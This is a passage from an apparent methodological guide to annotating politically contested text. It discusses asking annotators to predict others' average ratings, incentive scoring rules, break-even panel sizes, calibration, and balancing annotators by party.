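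Judging faces also differs from judging partisan text. People disagreed about these photographs because the expressions were hard to read, and Chung and colleagues expected their method to suit only tasks of this kind. They doubted it would work for judging whether a political speech is liberal or conservative, because a strong personal bias might keep people from considering how others see the speech. The party experiments have since shown that partisans can give similar predictions, but those predictions were too low for some texts, so the doubt was reasonable. No experiment seems to have compared these formats on political text.

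For now, a team with a yes-or-no label should probably ask annotators to predict what share of others would say yes, and a team with a rating scale should ask them to predict the average rating. The tick-all format is worth trying when a task has four or more labels, many of the texts are ambiguous and the budget covers only one or two annotators per text.

### Wording the question

Here is a complete question for the minimum-wage sentence:

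> Imagine that 1,000 American adults, 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, read the same instructions as you and then rated this sentence from 0 (definitely not an argument) to 1 (definitely an argument). What would their average rating be? Give the lowest and highest values you think are likely.

The team should ask annotators to "imagine" the survey if nobody has carried it out. If the team has collected such ratings and pays annotators for matching them, it should say so and give the actual number of people surveyed.

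Asking how "most people" would rate a sentence is different from asking how people would rate it "on average". If 70% of the population would rate a sentence 0.9 and the other 30% would rate it 0.1, most people would say 0.9, but the average is 0.66. An annotator who answers the wrong question will be off by 0.24 even if they predict everyone's rating correctly. If only some annotators confused the two questions, that would add a good deal of variance.

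"What would most people say?" is also different from "What is best for most people?" An annotator may expect most people to label a crude joke about a senator "not hateful" and still believe that most people would be better off if the platform removed it. To answer the second question, annotators have to give their own views of what a platform should do, which brings back the political disagreement the team was trying to avoid. A survey also can't check their answers, so the team can't measure the systematic error or pay for accuracy. "What would a reasonable person say?" has a similar problem, because people tend to think that reasonable people agree with them.

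A short quiz helps check whether annotators have understood the task. Chung and colleagues put one at the end of their instructions and excluded the workers who failed it. For the question above, the quiz could describe an annotator who rates a sentence 0.9 but expects others to rate it 0.5 on average, and ask which number that annotator should enter.

Chung and colleagues also suggest showing annotators a few examples with the real distribution of answers, so that they learn how others label. The team would first have to collect those distributions. The examples should include both highly rated and poorly rated texts, or annotators may only learn to give the same number every time.

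### Asking for the judgement first, second or not at all

The party experiments always asked for the annotator's own judgement before the prediction, so the evidence for a smaller partisan gap applies to that order. Asking for the prediction first could distort the annotator's own judgement, because someone who has just estimated that 80% of people find a comment hateful may hesitate to call it harmless. If annotators' own judgements moved towards their predictions, the team would underestimate both the original partisan gap and the systematic error, which is a serious problem if it needs those judgements as a check.

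Asking only for the prediction is cheaper, though often not by much, because the annotator has to read the text either way. If reading takes 20 seconds and each answer takes 5, asking both questions takes 30 seconds instead of 25. The saving is proportionally larger on very short texts. Asking both questions lets the team measure the partisan gap in its annotators' own judgements, look for texts where the predictions are suspiciously far from those judgements, and go back to using the judgements if the predictions turn out badly.

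A team could also ask the two questions in separate rounds, collecting all of the annotators' own judgements first and their predictions an hour or a day later. Annotators would be less likely to remember their earlier ratings, but they would have to read every text twice.

Market researchers who ask people to predict other customers' preferences also have to choose between using the same people in both conditions and using separate groups. *Predicted preference conjoint analysis* (2021) reports three experiments on streaming players and fitness trackers that used the same people in both conditions, and a fourth on smartwatches that used separate groups as additional validation. If a labelling team wants some annotators to give only predictions, it should ask them only for predictions on every text, because people who have given their own judgement on some texts may silently do so for the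 rest.

### Paying for an accurate range

To pay annotators for accurate predictions, a team needs to know the actual average judgement for at least some texts. It can hide a few of these texts among the others and base a bonus on them alone. Annotators don't know which texts count, so they have a reason to take care with all of them. With 20 such texts and 100 people from each of two parties, the team has to collect 4,000 judgements of people's own views before it can pay any bonuses, but it can also use those judgements to measure the systematic error.

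The simplest bonus falls with the square of the error, so an annotator who wants to earn as much as possible should report the average they expect. However, the penalty for small errors is tiny. If the bonus is 50 pence × (1 − error²), someone who predicts 0.57 when the truth is 0.67 loses half a penny. The team could increase the penalty so that an error of 0.10 costs 10 pence, but an error of more than about 0.22 would then make the bonus negative.

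Jakobsen and colleagues asked for a range and paid according to the Most Likely Interval rule. Schlag and van der Weele (2015), in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, designed it to reveal both what people think is most likely and how sure they are. If the annotator gives a lower bound L and an upper bound U on a scale from a to b, and the true value is x, then

payment = (1 − (U − L)/(b − a))^g if x lies between L and U, and 0 otherwise

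where g = (1 − γ)/γ. The team chooses γ, a number between 0 and 1. A higher γ makes wide ranges less costly, so annotators give wider ones. The party experiments set this parameter to ½, which makes g equal to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the payment is then simply 1 minus the width of the range.

For example, with a maximum bonus of 50 pence and a true average of 0.67, an annotator who answers "0.50 to 0.70" earns 40 pence, because the range contains the average and is 0.20 wide. An answer of "0.50 to 0.65" earns nothing, because it misses the average. An answer of "0.40 to 1.00" is almost sure to contain the average but earns only 20 pence, because it is 0.60 wide.

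The next table shows how an annotator should choose if they think the average is around 0.60 and their uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Range | Chance that it contains the average | Bonus if it does | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 38% | 45p | 17p |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 68% | 40p | 27p |
| 0.45 to 0.75 | 87% | 35p | 30p |
| 0.30 to 0.90 | 99.7% | 20p | 20p |

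The best range is about 0.30 wide. It would be about 0.41 wide for an annotator who is twice as uncertain, so the width gives the team some information about how sure people are. Schlag and van der Weele prove that anyone who is neutral towards risk or dislikes it will believe the best range has at least a probability γ of containing the true value. People who dislike risk give wider ranges.

The proof relies on annotators thinking that one value is the most likely and that values further from it are less likely. An annotator who expects an average of either 0.3 or 0.8, depending on how people read an ambiguous word, can't express that well with a single range. Asking for a best guess as well as the range would help in such cases, and would also keep wide ranges from pulling the label towards the middle of the scale.

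Schlag and van der Weele describe an experiment in which 64 people played a game. Each player chose a number from 110 to 170 and guessed a range that would contain another player's choice. In the first round, the ranges were about 18 points wide on average, or 30% of the scale. In the second round, the average range contained the most common choice in both versions of the game. The spoken instructions omitted the payment formula. Participants heard that a wrong guess earned nothing and that a correct guess earned more if the range was narrower. A labelling team can explain the bonus in the same way.

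*The Wisdom of Multiple Guesses* (Ugander, Drapeau and Guestrin, 2015) proposes a question that is even easier to explain. People make two guesses, and their payment depends on how close the better one is, so a near miss is still rewarded, unlike under the Most Likely Interval rule. If someone's uncertainty is symmetric and has a shape such as the normal distribution, their best guesses are the values they think have a 25% and a 75% chance of being too high. The annotator in the table should guess about 0.53 and 0.67. In guessing games on Mechanical Turk, people who made two guesses gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who were asked for the 25%-to-75% range under a more complicated payment rule.

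Ugander and colleagues also reduced the error of the pooled estimate by giving more weight to people whose own guesses were close together. This weighting would help less with partisan text if most annotators make the same mistake, as they did on the Democratic-stance arguments, because confident annotators can make it too.

### Which average to score

Jakobsen and colleagues describe the true value x in one place as the group's average response and in another as the average midpoint of the participants' ranges. The first version rewards annotators for predicting other people's judgements, and the second for predicting other people's predictions.

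The bonus could differ greatly between the two definitions. On the Democratic-stance arguments in Experiment 1, the average judgement was about 0.67 and the average prediction about 0.58. Someone who knew the true average and answered "0.60 to 0.74" would earn 86% of the maximum bonus under the first definition and nothing under the second. An annotator who understood the second definition would have a reason to repeat an error they expected others to make.

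If the instructions described the target as others' average rating, the confusion would have affected who received a bonus much more than what people answered. A team that reuses the published code should still make sure it scores predictions against judgements.

### Paying when the true average is unknown

Bayesian Truth Serum lets a team score answers without a known average. Annotators give their own label and predict the share of annotators who will choose each label. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, write the score as

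score = log(x_j / y_j) + α · Σ_k x_k · log(p_k / x_k)

Here j is the label the annotator chose, x_k is the share of all annotators who chose label k, and p_k is the share this annotator predicted for it. The number y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for label k, and α sets how much the predictions count.

The first part is the information score, which is positive when a label is more common than people predicted. The second part is the prediction score, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

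Suppose 60 of 100 annotators label a sentence "argument" and 40 label it "not an argument", but nearly all had predicted an even split. With natural logarithms and α = 1, four of them would score as follows.

| Own label | Prediction (argument/not) | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 60/40 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Argument | 90/10 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
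| Not an argument | 60/40 | −0.22 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Not an argument | 50/50 | −0.22 | −0.02 | −0.24 |

Those who chose "not an argument" would have scored more by choosing "argument", but they couldn't have known that in advance. The method relies on people tending to treat their own answer as evidence of how others will answer. Someone who reads the sentence as "not an argument" expects that reading to be more common than people who disagree do, so they expect the average prediction to underestimate it. If the others are honest and everyone reasons as in Dawes's calculation, an annotator can expect an information score of about 0.14 for the honest label and −0.63 for the other one. The surprisingly popular rule also compares actual with predicted shares, but uses the comparison to choose the final label.

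The score has two drawbacks for partisan labelling. It works best with many respondents, so a team with three annotators per text could use it only on a few texts that everyone labels. It also compares predictions with the annotators' own answers. If two thirds of the annotators are Democrats, someone who correctly predicts the answers of a population that is half Democrats and half Republicans will lose points, unless the team first reweights the annotators' answers by party.

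### Whether bonuses improve the answers

Frank and colleagues tested the method on Mechanical Turk with tasks that tempted people to lie. In one, people flipped a coin five times and earned a cent for each "heads" they reported. Honest reports would have included 50% tails on average. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43%, and the 1,822 who were told about an honesty score reported 47%. In a second task, people earned more for reporting higher dice rolls. The chi-squared statistic, which is larger the more reports differ from those expected of fair dice, was 387 in the control group and 148 among people told about the score. When people could also see the score next to each option, the statistic was 101, but the further improvement was not significant.

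People in the scored groups could win an extra 50 cents if they ranked in the top third, ten times the most anyone could gain by lying about five coin flips. They were also told that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting whether people tell the truth. Frank and colleagues kept the scoring formula secret from participants, so the bonus and the warning alone may explain the results. Annotators seldom have a financial reason to lie about whether a sentence is an argument. They are more likely to rush, and this experiment didn't test whether scoring makes people read more carefully.

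Shaw and colleagues compared a range of social and financial incentives on a task closer to text labelling, in which online workers analysed content. The workers did better when they had to think about their peers' responses and money depended on it, while the other schemes generally had weak effects. Because the question and the money were combined, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement. Accuracy meant analysing the content correctly, so the result suggests that thinking about others can improve people's own answers, but doesn't show that they can predict a population's average.

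In the party experiments, the bonuses had no clear effect (p = 0.07 and 0.88). They totalled £129, only pennies per participant. Larger bonuses might have worked better, but they wouldn't have helped participants who didn't know the answer. Paying for accuracy also failed to correct the exaggerated estimates of each party's make-up in Ahler and Sood's survey.

A fair flat wage is a reasonable choice for predictions. Chung and colleagues paid everyone $1.20, whichever answer format they used. A small bonus for accurate predictions on texts where the average judgement is known does little harm if the team can explain it in two sentences. Paying people when their own judgement agrees with other annotators' is riskier, because it gives them a reason to report what they expect others to say. The team would then have two sets of predictions and no personal judgements to check them against.

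## Setting the number of annotators and correcting the predictions

Besides choosing a question and setting the pay, a team has to decide how many people should label each text. That number affects which question to ask.

### The break-even number

Suppose n annotators come from a pool of half Democrats and half Republicans, and the reference population has the same make-up. Their average judgement then differs from the population's only by chance:

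expected squared error of judgements = V_J / n

V_J is the variance of people's own judgements of the text. Predictions have a smaller variance, V_P, but also a systematic error, b, which stays the same however many people predict:

expected squared error of predictions = b² + V_P / n

The two are equal when n reaches the break-even number:

break-even number = (V_J − V_P) / b²

With fewer annotators than the break-even number, their average prediction is usually closer to the population's average judgement than their own average judgement is, and with more annotators the reverse is usually true. In the example of six annotators and the minimum-wage sentence, the variance was 0.047 for judgements and 0.002 for predictions, and the predictions' systematic error was 0.16. The break-even number is therefore about 1.8, which is why predictions were more accurate with one annotator but not with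 six.

The systematic error matters most because the formula squares it. If the variances differ by 0.06, an error of 0.10 gives a break-even number of 6 annotators, an error of 0.05 gives 24, and an error of 0.02 gives 150.

Yes-or-no tasks tend to have higher break-even numbers than rating scales, because one yes-or-no answer gives little information about the share of people who would say yes. If 60% would say yes, the variance of annotators' own judgements is 0.24. Predictions of that share with a standard deviation of 0.20 and a systematic error of 0.10 would break even at 20 annotators.

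In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) derived a more general formula that allows people's biases to differ and their errors to be correlated. They found that averaging almost always beats relying on one member of a group, even when the members are biased. In one set of sports predictions they re-analysed, the crowd was not particularly accurate but still did better than its individual members. A team therefore can't conclude that the systematic error is small just because averaged predictions beat single ones.

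They also found that a group gains most from members whose errors run in opposite directions. This is a reason to recruit equal numbers from each party for every text rather than draw annotators at random from a balanced pool. If the parties' mean ratings differ by 0.30 and ratings within each party have a standard deviation of 0.30, recruiting equal numbers reduces the variance of the average rating by a fifth.

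### Why 19 annotators is a misleading threshold

Jakobsen and colleagues estimated the break-even number by resampling. They drew panels of different sizes from their participants' answers and measured how far each panel's average was from the population average. Predictions were closer than the annotators' own judgements with fewer than 19 annotators per text, or up to about 40 when all the annotators came from one party. Most projects have between one and five annotators per text, so these results seem to strongly favour asking for predictions.

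However, the figure of 19 combines two very different cases. The averages and standard deviations from Experiment 1 give a separate break-even number for each kind of argument.

| | Democratic-stance arguments | Republican-stance arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of own judgements | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation of predictions | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Systematic error | −0.095 | −0.005 |
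| Break-even number | About 6 | Hundreds or more |

For the Republican-stance arguments, the formula gives a break-even number of more than 3,000 annotators per text. The published averages have only two decimals, so the real systematic error could be between zero and about 0.015. Even an error of 0.015 would put the break-even number near 400, which is more annotators per text than any labelling project hires.

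The next table shows the typical error, meaning the square root of the expected squared error, for different panel sizes.

| Annotators per text | Democratic-stance: judgements | Democratic-stance: predictions | Republican-stance: judgements | Republican-stance: predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
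| 20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Averaging the squared errors over both kinds of argument gives a break-even number of about 16, close to the 19 from the resampling. If a team with ten annotators relied on the figure of 19, it would choose predictions for all the arguments and get worse labels for the Democratic-stance ones.

The threshold is higher for a one-party pool because own judgements then have a systematic error too. A panel of Democrats, for example, misses the balanced average by half the partisan gap. The formula therefore divides by the difference between the squared systematic errors of predictions and own judgements. On the Democratic-stance arguments, the break-even number rises to about 14 for a panel of Democrats but stays at about 6 for a panel of Republicans, whose predictions were even further below the true average. On the Republican-stance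 arguments, predictions from either party are more accurate than that party's own judgements at any panel size.

These calculations are approximate, because the published standard deviations describe each participant's average over two arguments, and ratings of a single argument vary more. The break-even number for the Democratic-stance arguments would stay at 6 if each person rated both arguments identically, but would rise to 12 if the two ratings were unrelated, because the variances for one argument would then be twice as large. The systematic error is also an average over two arguments. Errors of 0.05 on one and 0.14 on the other would fit the published figures, but would give break-even numbers of about 22 and 3.

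By the same figures, a single prediction was as accurate as the average of two or three people's own judgements on the Democratic-stance arguments, and of about five on the Republican-stance ones. Voters do much better when they predict elections. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that people asked who will win respond as if they had polled twenty friends. In 345 state-level presidential races, with an average of only 38 respondents per race, the candidate most respondents expected to win did so 279 times, while the candidate most of them intended to vote for won 239 times. Voters hear friends and family talk about an election for months, but few annotators have heard anyone discuss whether a sentence is an argument.

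### Estimating the break-even number in a pilot

Because the break-even number differs so much between texts, a team has to estimate its own break-even number with a pilot. The pilot needs a balanced group of annotators who answer both questions about the same texts. The team should pick those texts at random from its dataset, since a pilot of only contested texts would give the wrong number for the rest.

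Suppose 30 Democrats and 30 Republicans each judge 30 texts and predict the average judgement of each. At half a minute per text, this takes 15 hours of annotators' time in total. The numbers below are invented, but the variances are similar to those in the party experiments.

The team first calculates the variance of the answers to each text and averages it over the texts. Suppose the result is 0.09 for own judgements and 0.0225 for predictions. For each text, the team then subtracts the average judgement from the average prediction and squares the difference. Suppose these squares average 0.0087.

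Part of that 0.0087 is noise, because 60 people's average judgement isn't exactly the population's. To estimate the noise, the team takes each annotator's prediction minus their own judgement, calculates the variance of these differences for each text, and divides it by the number of annotators. If the variance is 0.073, the noise is 0.073 / 60, or about 0.0012. Subtracting it leaves a squared systematic error of 0.0075, and the break-even number is

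(0.09 − 0.0225) / 0.0075 = 9

Skipping this correction makes predictions look worse than they are. With only 15 people per text, predictions with no systematic error would still seem to break even at about 14 annotators.

With 30 texts, the estimated break-even number of 9 annotators has an error range of about 6 to 19. That is precise enough for a team planning to hire 3 or 30 annotators per text. A team planning to hire 10 can't tell which question is better, but the wrong choice would make little difference because the two questions produce similar errors near the break-even number.

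The team can use the same figures to work out how many annotators it needs for a given accuracy. Nine are enough for a typical error of 0.10, whichever question they answer. Reducing the typical error to 0.05 takes 36 annotators giving their own judgements. Uncorrected predictions can't reach 0.05 however many the team collects, because their systematic error alone is typically about 0.09.

### Calibrating predictions against judgements

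A team can also use the pilot to correct the predictions. Suppose the 30 texts have true averages with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15, while the predictions average 0.55, which is too low. The predictions are also too close together. When one text's true average is 0.10 higher than another's, its average prediction is only 0.06 higher. The predictions for individual texts are off by a further 0.04 or so in either direction.

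Regression can correct the overall shift and the bunching. The team fits a straight line that gives the average judgement for any average prediction:

label = c + d × average prediction

If the team estimates the slope d from the averages of all 60 annotators, it gets about 1.4. Applying this slope spreads the predictions out again, but it also amplifies the noise. Averages from a panel of three are much noisier than averages from all 60, so applying the slope to them would raise the typical error from 0.12 without the correction to 0.13 with it.

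The line should instead come from panels of the size the team will actually use. The team draws three of the 60 annotators at random, averages their predictions for each text, and pairs each average with the average judgement of the other 57 people. It repeats this a few thousand times and fits one line to all the pairs. In this example the result is

label = 0.16 + 0.8 × average prediction

An average prediction of 0.40 becomes 0.48, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.72. The typical error falls to 0.11.

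Annotators' own judgements should be corrected in the same way. If three people's judgements average 0.95, the average is probably high partly by chance, so the best estimate for that text is lower. For panels of three, the line is 0.34 + 0.43 × average judgement, which turns 0.95 into 0.75. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and Rothschild and Wolfers used it for election polls. They adjusted each poll's result towards a closer race, with larger adjustments for smaller polls. They also subtracted the survey's average lean towards the Democrats.

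The table gives the typical errors in the invented pilot before and after calibration. The last column uses both answers in one regression.

| Annotators per text | Judgements, raw | Predictions, raw | Judgements, calibrated | Predictions, calibrated | Both, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
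| 30 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

With three annotators, the predictions' lead of 0.05 almost disappears. Much of their advantage in small panels came from staying close to the typical text, and a team can move annotators' own judgements closer to it with simple arithmetic. These numbers depend on the invented pilot, and predictions would keep more of their lead if annotators knew more about how texts differ. But a team with a balanced pool should try calibrating its annotators' own judgements before paying for predictions.

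Predictions keep a clearer advantage when the pool is unbalanced. On the Republican-stance arguments, calibrating with the lines above would shrink the gap between an all-Democrat and an all-Republican panel from 0.12 to about 0.05 for annotators' own judgements, and from 0.03 to about 0.02 for predictions.

Asking annotators for both their own judgement and a prediction is slightly more accurate than asking for either alone. With the reading and answering times assumed earlier, the second question adds about a fifth to the cost. In the invented pilot, spending that money on more people's own judgements would help less. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) offers some evidence that people's own answers contain information that their predictions lack. Respondents answered questions about state capitals, trivia, art prices and skin lesions, and predicted how others would answer.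 For each respondent, McCoy regressed the true share of people giving an answer on that respondent's prediction and own answer. Depending on the study, the own answer added significant information for 50% to 75% of respondents, who had given their own view too little weight when they predicted.

A straight-line correction leaves the texts in the same order, so it doesn't help a team that only wants to find the most hateful comments. It also applies the same correction to every text, although participants in the party experiments underestimated the ratings of Democratic-stance arguments but not Republican-stance ones. If a pilot shows a similar pattern, the team should give each kind of text its own constant c. The team should also fit the line on some of the pilot texts and test it on the rest, because a line fitted to 30 texts usually fits those texts a little better than new ones.

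### Warning signs

Predictions near the middle of the scale are the easiest problem to spot. In McCoy's studies, 56% of predictions about trivia questions were within 10 percentage points of an even split, compared with 19% of art professionals' predictions of how their peers would price artworks. Only the trivia study recruited from Mechanical Turk, where many labelling teams find their annotators, although the topic may also have contributed to the difference. Some texts do divide people evenly, so a team should check whether predictions rise with the true average judgements. If texts with average judgements of 0.30 and 0.80 both get predictions of about 0.50, the predictions contain almost no information that calibration could use to tell the texts apart.

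High agreement between annotators is not enough to trust their labels, as the abortion comments in the study by Weerasooriya and colleagues showed. Predictions can score higher than own judgements on measures of agreement even when the predictions contain a large systematic error. In the invented pilot, differences between texts account for 30% of the variation in predictions but only 20% of the variation in own judgements. A team that compared only these percentages would choose predictions even with 30 annotators per text, where own judgements are clearly more accurate.

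Predictions that repeat the annotator's own judgement are also a problem because they add no information. A few annotators will give them honestly because they expect others to agree with them. If a large share of predictions match the annotators' own judgements, people have probably misunderstood the question. McCoy suggests asking respondents who give the same prediction for every question to consider whether they really believe it.

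### The surprisingly popular rule

Other methods that combine people's own answers with their predictions look for the correct answer to a question, which may differ from the average answer. The best-known is the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. It picks the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted.

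They illustrate the rule with the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, and many of them know that others will get it wrong. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the statement were false, and 90% if it were true. People who know these percentages but aren't sure whether the statement is true will predict a share between 60% and 90%. The statement is false, so the actual share is 60%. This makes "yes" less popular than predicted, so the rule picks "no".

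Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule always finds the best answer the evidence allows when respondents are ideal, meaning that they share the same background knowledge and reason correctly from it. They tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The rule picks the majority's answer when people predict an even split, and the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the general knowledge questions.

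In the art study, both professionals and laypeople were reluctant to say that a work cost more than $30,000. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, and a majority vote of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

This is useful when a label has a correct answer that only some annotators know. Suppose a platform bans slurs, and a comment contains an obscure one that a quarter of annotators recognise. If people predict on average that 10% will mark the comment as a violation, and 25% do, the rule correctly labels it a violation because the share is higher than predicted. The majority or the average would miss it. The rule needs far more than the usual three annotators, because three people drawn at random have a 42% chance of including nobody who recognises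 the slur.

The rule is unsuitable for measuring a population's average reading. Suppose 40% of people find a comment toxic and annotators predict 30%, an underestimate of the sort that Amin and colleagues found. The rule labels the comment "toxic", although 60% of people disagree. A team that wants to know how people read the comment can simply use the 40%. The higher-than-predicted share shows only that annotators guessed too low, whereas in the Philadelphia example it pointed to a fact that a minority knew.

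The assumption of shared background knowledge is also less plausible for partisan groups. McCoy discusses a secret sect whose leader has told members that the world will end tomorrow. If everyone were asked, more people would say yes than outsiders expect, so the rule would wrongly predict the end of the world. McCoy suggests that the rule might fail because the sect and everyone else start from different beliefs. Democrats and Republicans are less closed off than a secret sect, but a claim that circulates mostly in one party's media could be surprisingly popular for the same reason.

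### Weighting annotators by their predictions

Later methods use predictions to decide whose answers should count for more. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, asked people how likely a statement was to be true and what others would say on average. They weighted each person's answer by the distance between the two numbers, because someone who knowingly departs from the crowd may have private information. On 500 school science statements, a version that also pushed the final estimates towards 0 or 1 beat the simple average by 6.6 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. They also compared it with minimal pivoting, Palley and Soll's earlier method, which moves the average answer away from the average prediction by the distance between the two.

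In *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) split people into those who think a statement is true and those who think it is false. Their method adopts the answer of the group that predicted the overall average more accurately. On 50 statements that a state's largest city is its capital, the method made 2 errors, while majority voting made 24. These statements are unusually hard for majority voting, since only 17 of the 50 are true.

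The six annotators' ratings of the minimum-wage sentence illustrate the effect of applying such methods to a population average. The calculation treats each rating as the probability that the sentence is an argument.

| Method | Label | Distance from the true average of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Average judgement | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Average prediction | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Weighting by distance from the predicted average | 0.76 | 0.04 |
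| Average judgement of the group that predicted better | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Minimal pivoting | 0.84 | 0.12 |

All three methods that combine the answers give a higher label than the simple average of own judgements, and are further from the truth. Weighting by distance gives no weight to the second Republican, because that annotator gave 0.55 for both answers, and the most weight to the Democrat who answered 0.95. That Democrat might know something the others don't if the question were factual, but when the question is how people read a sentence, the weighting favours whoever thinks their own reading is most unusual.

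*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) presents a model that estimates each person's expertise and infers the most probable answer, even if only a minority chose it. McCoy and Prelec compare it with models that assume the consensus is correct.

*Whose data can we trust* (Radas and Prelec, 2019) describes a method closer to one a labelling team could adapt. Participants said whether they would buy a new product and predicted what percentage of others would. The method then gave more weight to the purchase intentions of those who predicted others' answers well. This made no significant difference in an experiment where "buying" meant entering a lottery. In two experiments with real sales, it reduced the error but did not eliminate it. For example, 36% of participants said they would buy a metal USB drive, but only 4% did. The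 weighted estimates ranged from 12% to 20%, depending on the statistical model.

Scoring predictions against an unbalanced panel favours the larger party, as it does with Bayesian Truth Serum, because people's predictions lean towards their own views. Weighting annotators by that score would give the larger party even more influence. The team should instead weight annotators' predictions by their accuracy on the hidden texts it uses for bonuses, where it knows the balanced average. With twenty such texts, it can estimate an annotator's average squared error to within about 30%, which is enough to identify people who are guessing but not to rank the careful ones.

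## Other ways to reduce the partisan gap

Asking for predictions makes Democrats and Republicans give more similar answers. A team can also accept their disagreement but keep it from distorting the final label, for example by hiring equal numbers of annotators from each party. Other remedies change the task or try to change how annotators approach it.

| Remedy | What the team needs | Main cost |
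|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each party | A screening survey and enough people from the smaller party | Slower recruitment |
| Reweighting or adjusting labels by party | Each annotator's party | Noisier labels for single texts, if the team reweights |
| Comparing texts in pairs | Software that turns comparisons into scores | Two texts to read for each answer |
| Letting two workers see each other's answers | Two workers online at the same time | Waiting time, and answers that influence each other |
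| Reminders about bias | A sentence or two in the task | Almost nothing |
| Training a model on separate labels | The party or identity behind each label | More work in training |
| Predictions | Balanced own judgements on a few dozen texts, as a check | Systematic error |

### Recruiting equal numbers from each party

A dataset can lean towards one party because more of its annotators support that party, even if they all work carefully. Van der Velden and colleagues point out that researchers often conflate disagreement with bias and so overlook this kind of sampling problem.

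Having equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans label each text corrects the partisan imbalance, but annotators from the smaller party then have to label more texts each. In a pool of 66 Democrats and 34 Republicans, each Republican has to label about twice as many texts as each Democrat, which gives a single Republican with unusual judgements a lot of influence over the dataset.

Balancing annotators by party can also leave other traits unbalanced. Weerasooriya and colleagues recruited equal numbers of women and men, but most of the Democrats were women, and men outnumbered women among the Independents. Some of the apparent difference between those two groups could therefore come from gender. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025), which examines labels for American images and Dutch texts, found that labels differed significantly with both the annotator's gender and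 their political identity. A team with the budget should set recruitment quotas for each combination of party and gender.

*Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of mixed panels. Mechanical Turk workers decided whether tweets from Russian disinformation accounts were political. They saw either only the question "Is this political?" or Twitter's official policy. The researchers treated two experts' labels as the correct answers and combined the answers of the two or three workers who had labelled each tweet.

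A majority vote did no better than individual workers. Of the tweets it marked as political, 73% to 75% were political, compared with 73% to 79% for individuals. The researchers therefore used a "one-yes" rule, which labels a tweet political if any team member does. Under this rule, the odds of a correct label were 2.2 times as high for politically mixed teams as for single-affiliation teams. In the study's statistical model, this corresponds to about 92% correct for mixed teams and about 83% for single-affiliation teams when workers were asked the bare question about tweets from news-sharing accounts.

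There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Three people are more likely than two to differ in affiliation, and the model did not account for team size. The published numbers are also inconsistent. A rule that labels a tweet political if at least one person says yes should find more of the political tweets than individuals do, yet the share found fell from about 70% to about 40%. Missing that many should have kept accuracy below 80%, but the paper reports 81% to 94%. The exclusions it lists would leave 281 participants, but it reports 468.

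Even if the effect is real, it concerns a task where experts had settled the right answer and one attentive person could supply it. When the goal is to measure a population's average reading, the case for recruiting equal numbers from each party is simpler, because the average of a balanced panel has no partisan lean, however large the gap between the parties.

### Reweighting and adjusting labels

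A team that already has its labels can still change how much each one counts. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* considers adjusting labels according to who gave them, weighting them to match a target population, and modelling groups of annotators separately.

The simplest reweighting averages each party's labels for a text and then averages the two results. Suppose four Democrats rate a sentence 0.80 on average and one Republican rates it 0.50. The plain average is 0.74, and the reweighted average is 0.65. The Republican's label counts as much as the four Democrats' labels combined, so if that person misread the sentence, half of the resulting error ends up in the final label.

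Adjustment avoids this by using the average gap across many texts. If Democrats rate this kind of sentence 0.10 higher than Republicans on average, the team subtracts 0.05 from each Democrat's rating and adds 0.05 to each Republican's. The label for the same sentence becomes 0.71. Most of the 0.30 difference between these particular people reflects chance, and adjustment does not remove that part.

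However, the team has to estimate the gap separately for each kind of text. In the party experiments, the gaps for the two kinds of argument were in opposite directions, so an adjustment based on their average would have changed almost nothing.

A statistical model can also adjust for each annotator's tendency to give high or low labels. Luo and colleagues had 30 to 50 labels from each annotator of their global warming statements, and their model estimated each person's tendency using party and other traits as a starting point. The more labels a person has given, the more such an estimate depends on those labels rather than on the person's traits. Suppose annotators' tendencies have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the remaining noise in each label has a standard deviation of 0.3. If someone's labels average 0.10 above what the model expects from their traits, the model should attribute about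 0.08 of that to the person's tendency after 40 labels, but only about 0.04 after five.

### Five annotators from a pool that is 66% Democratic

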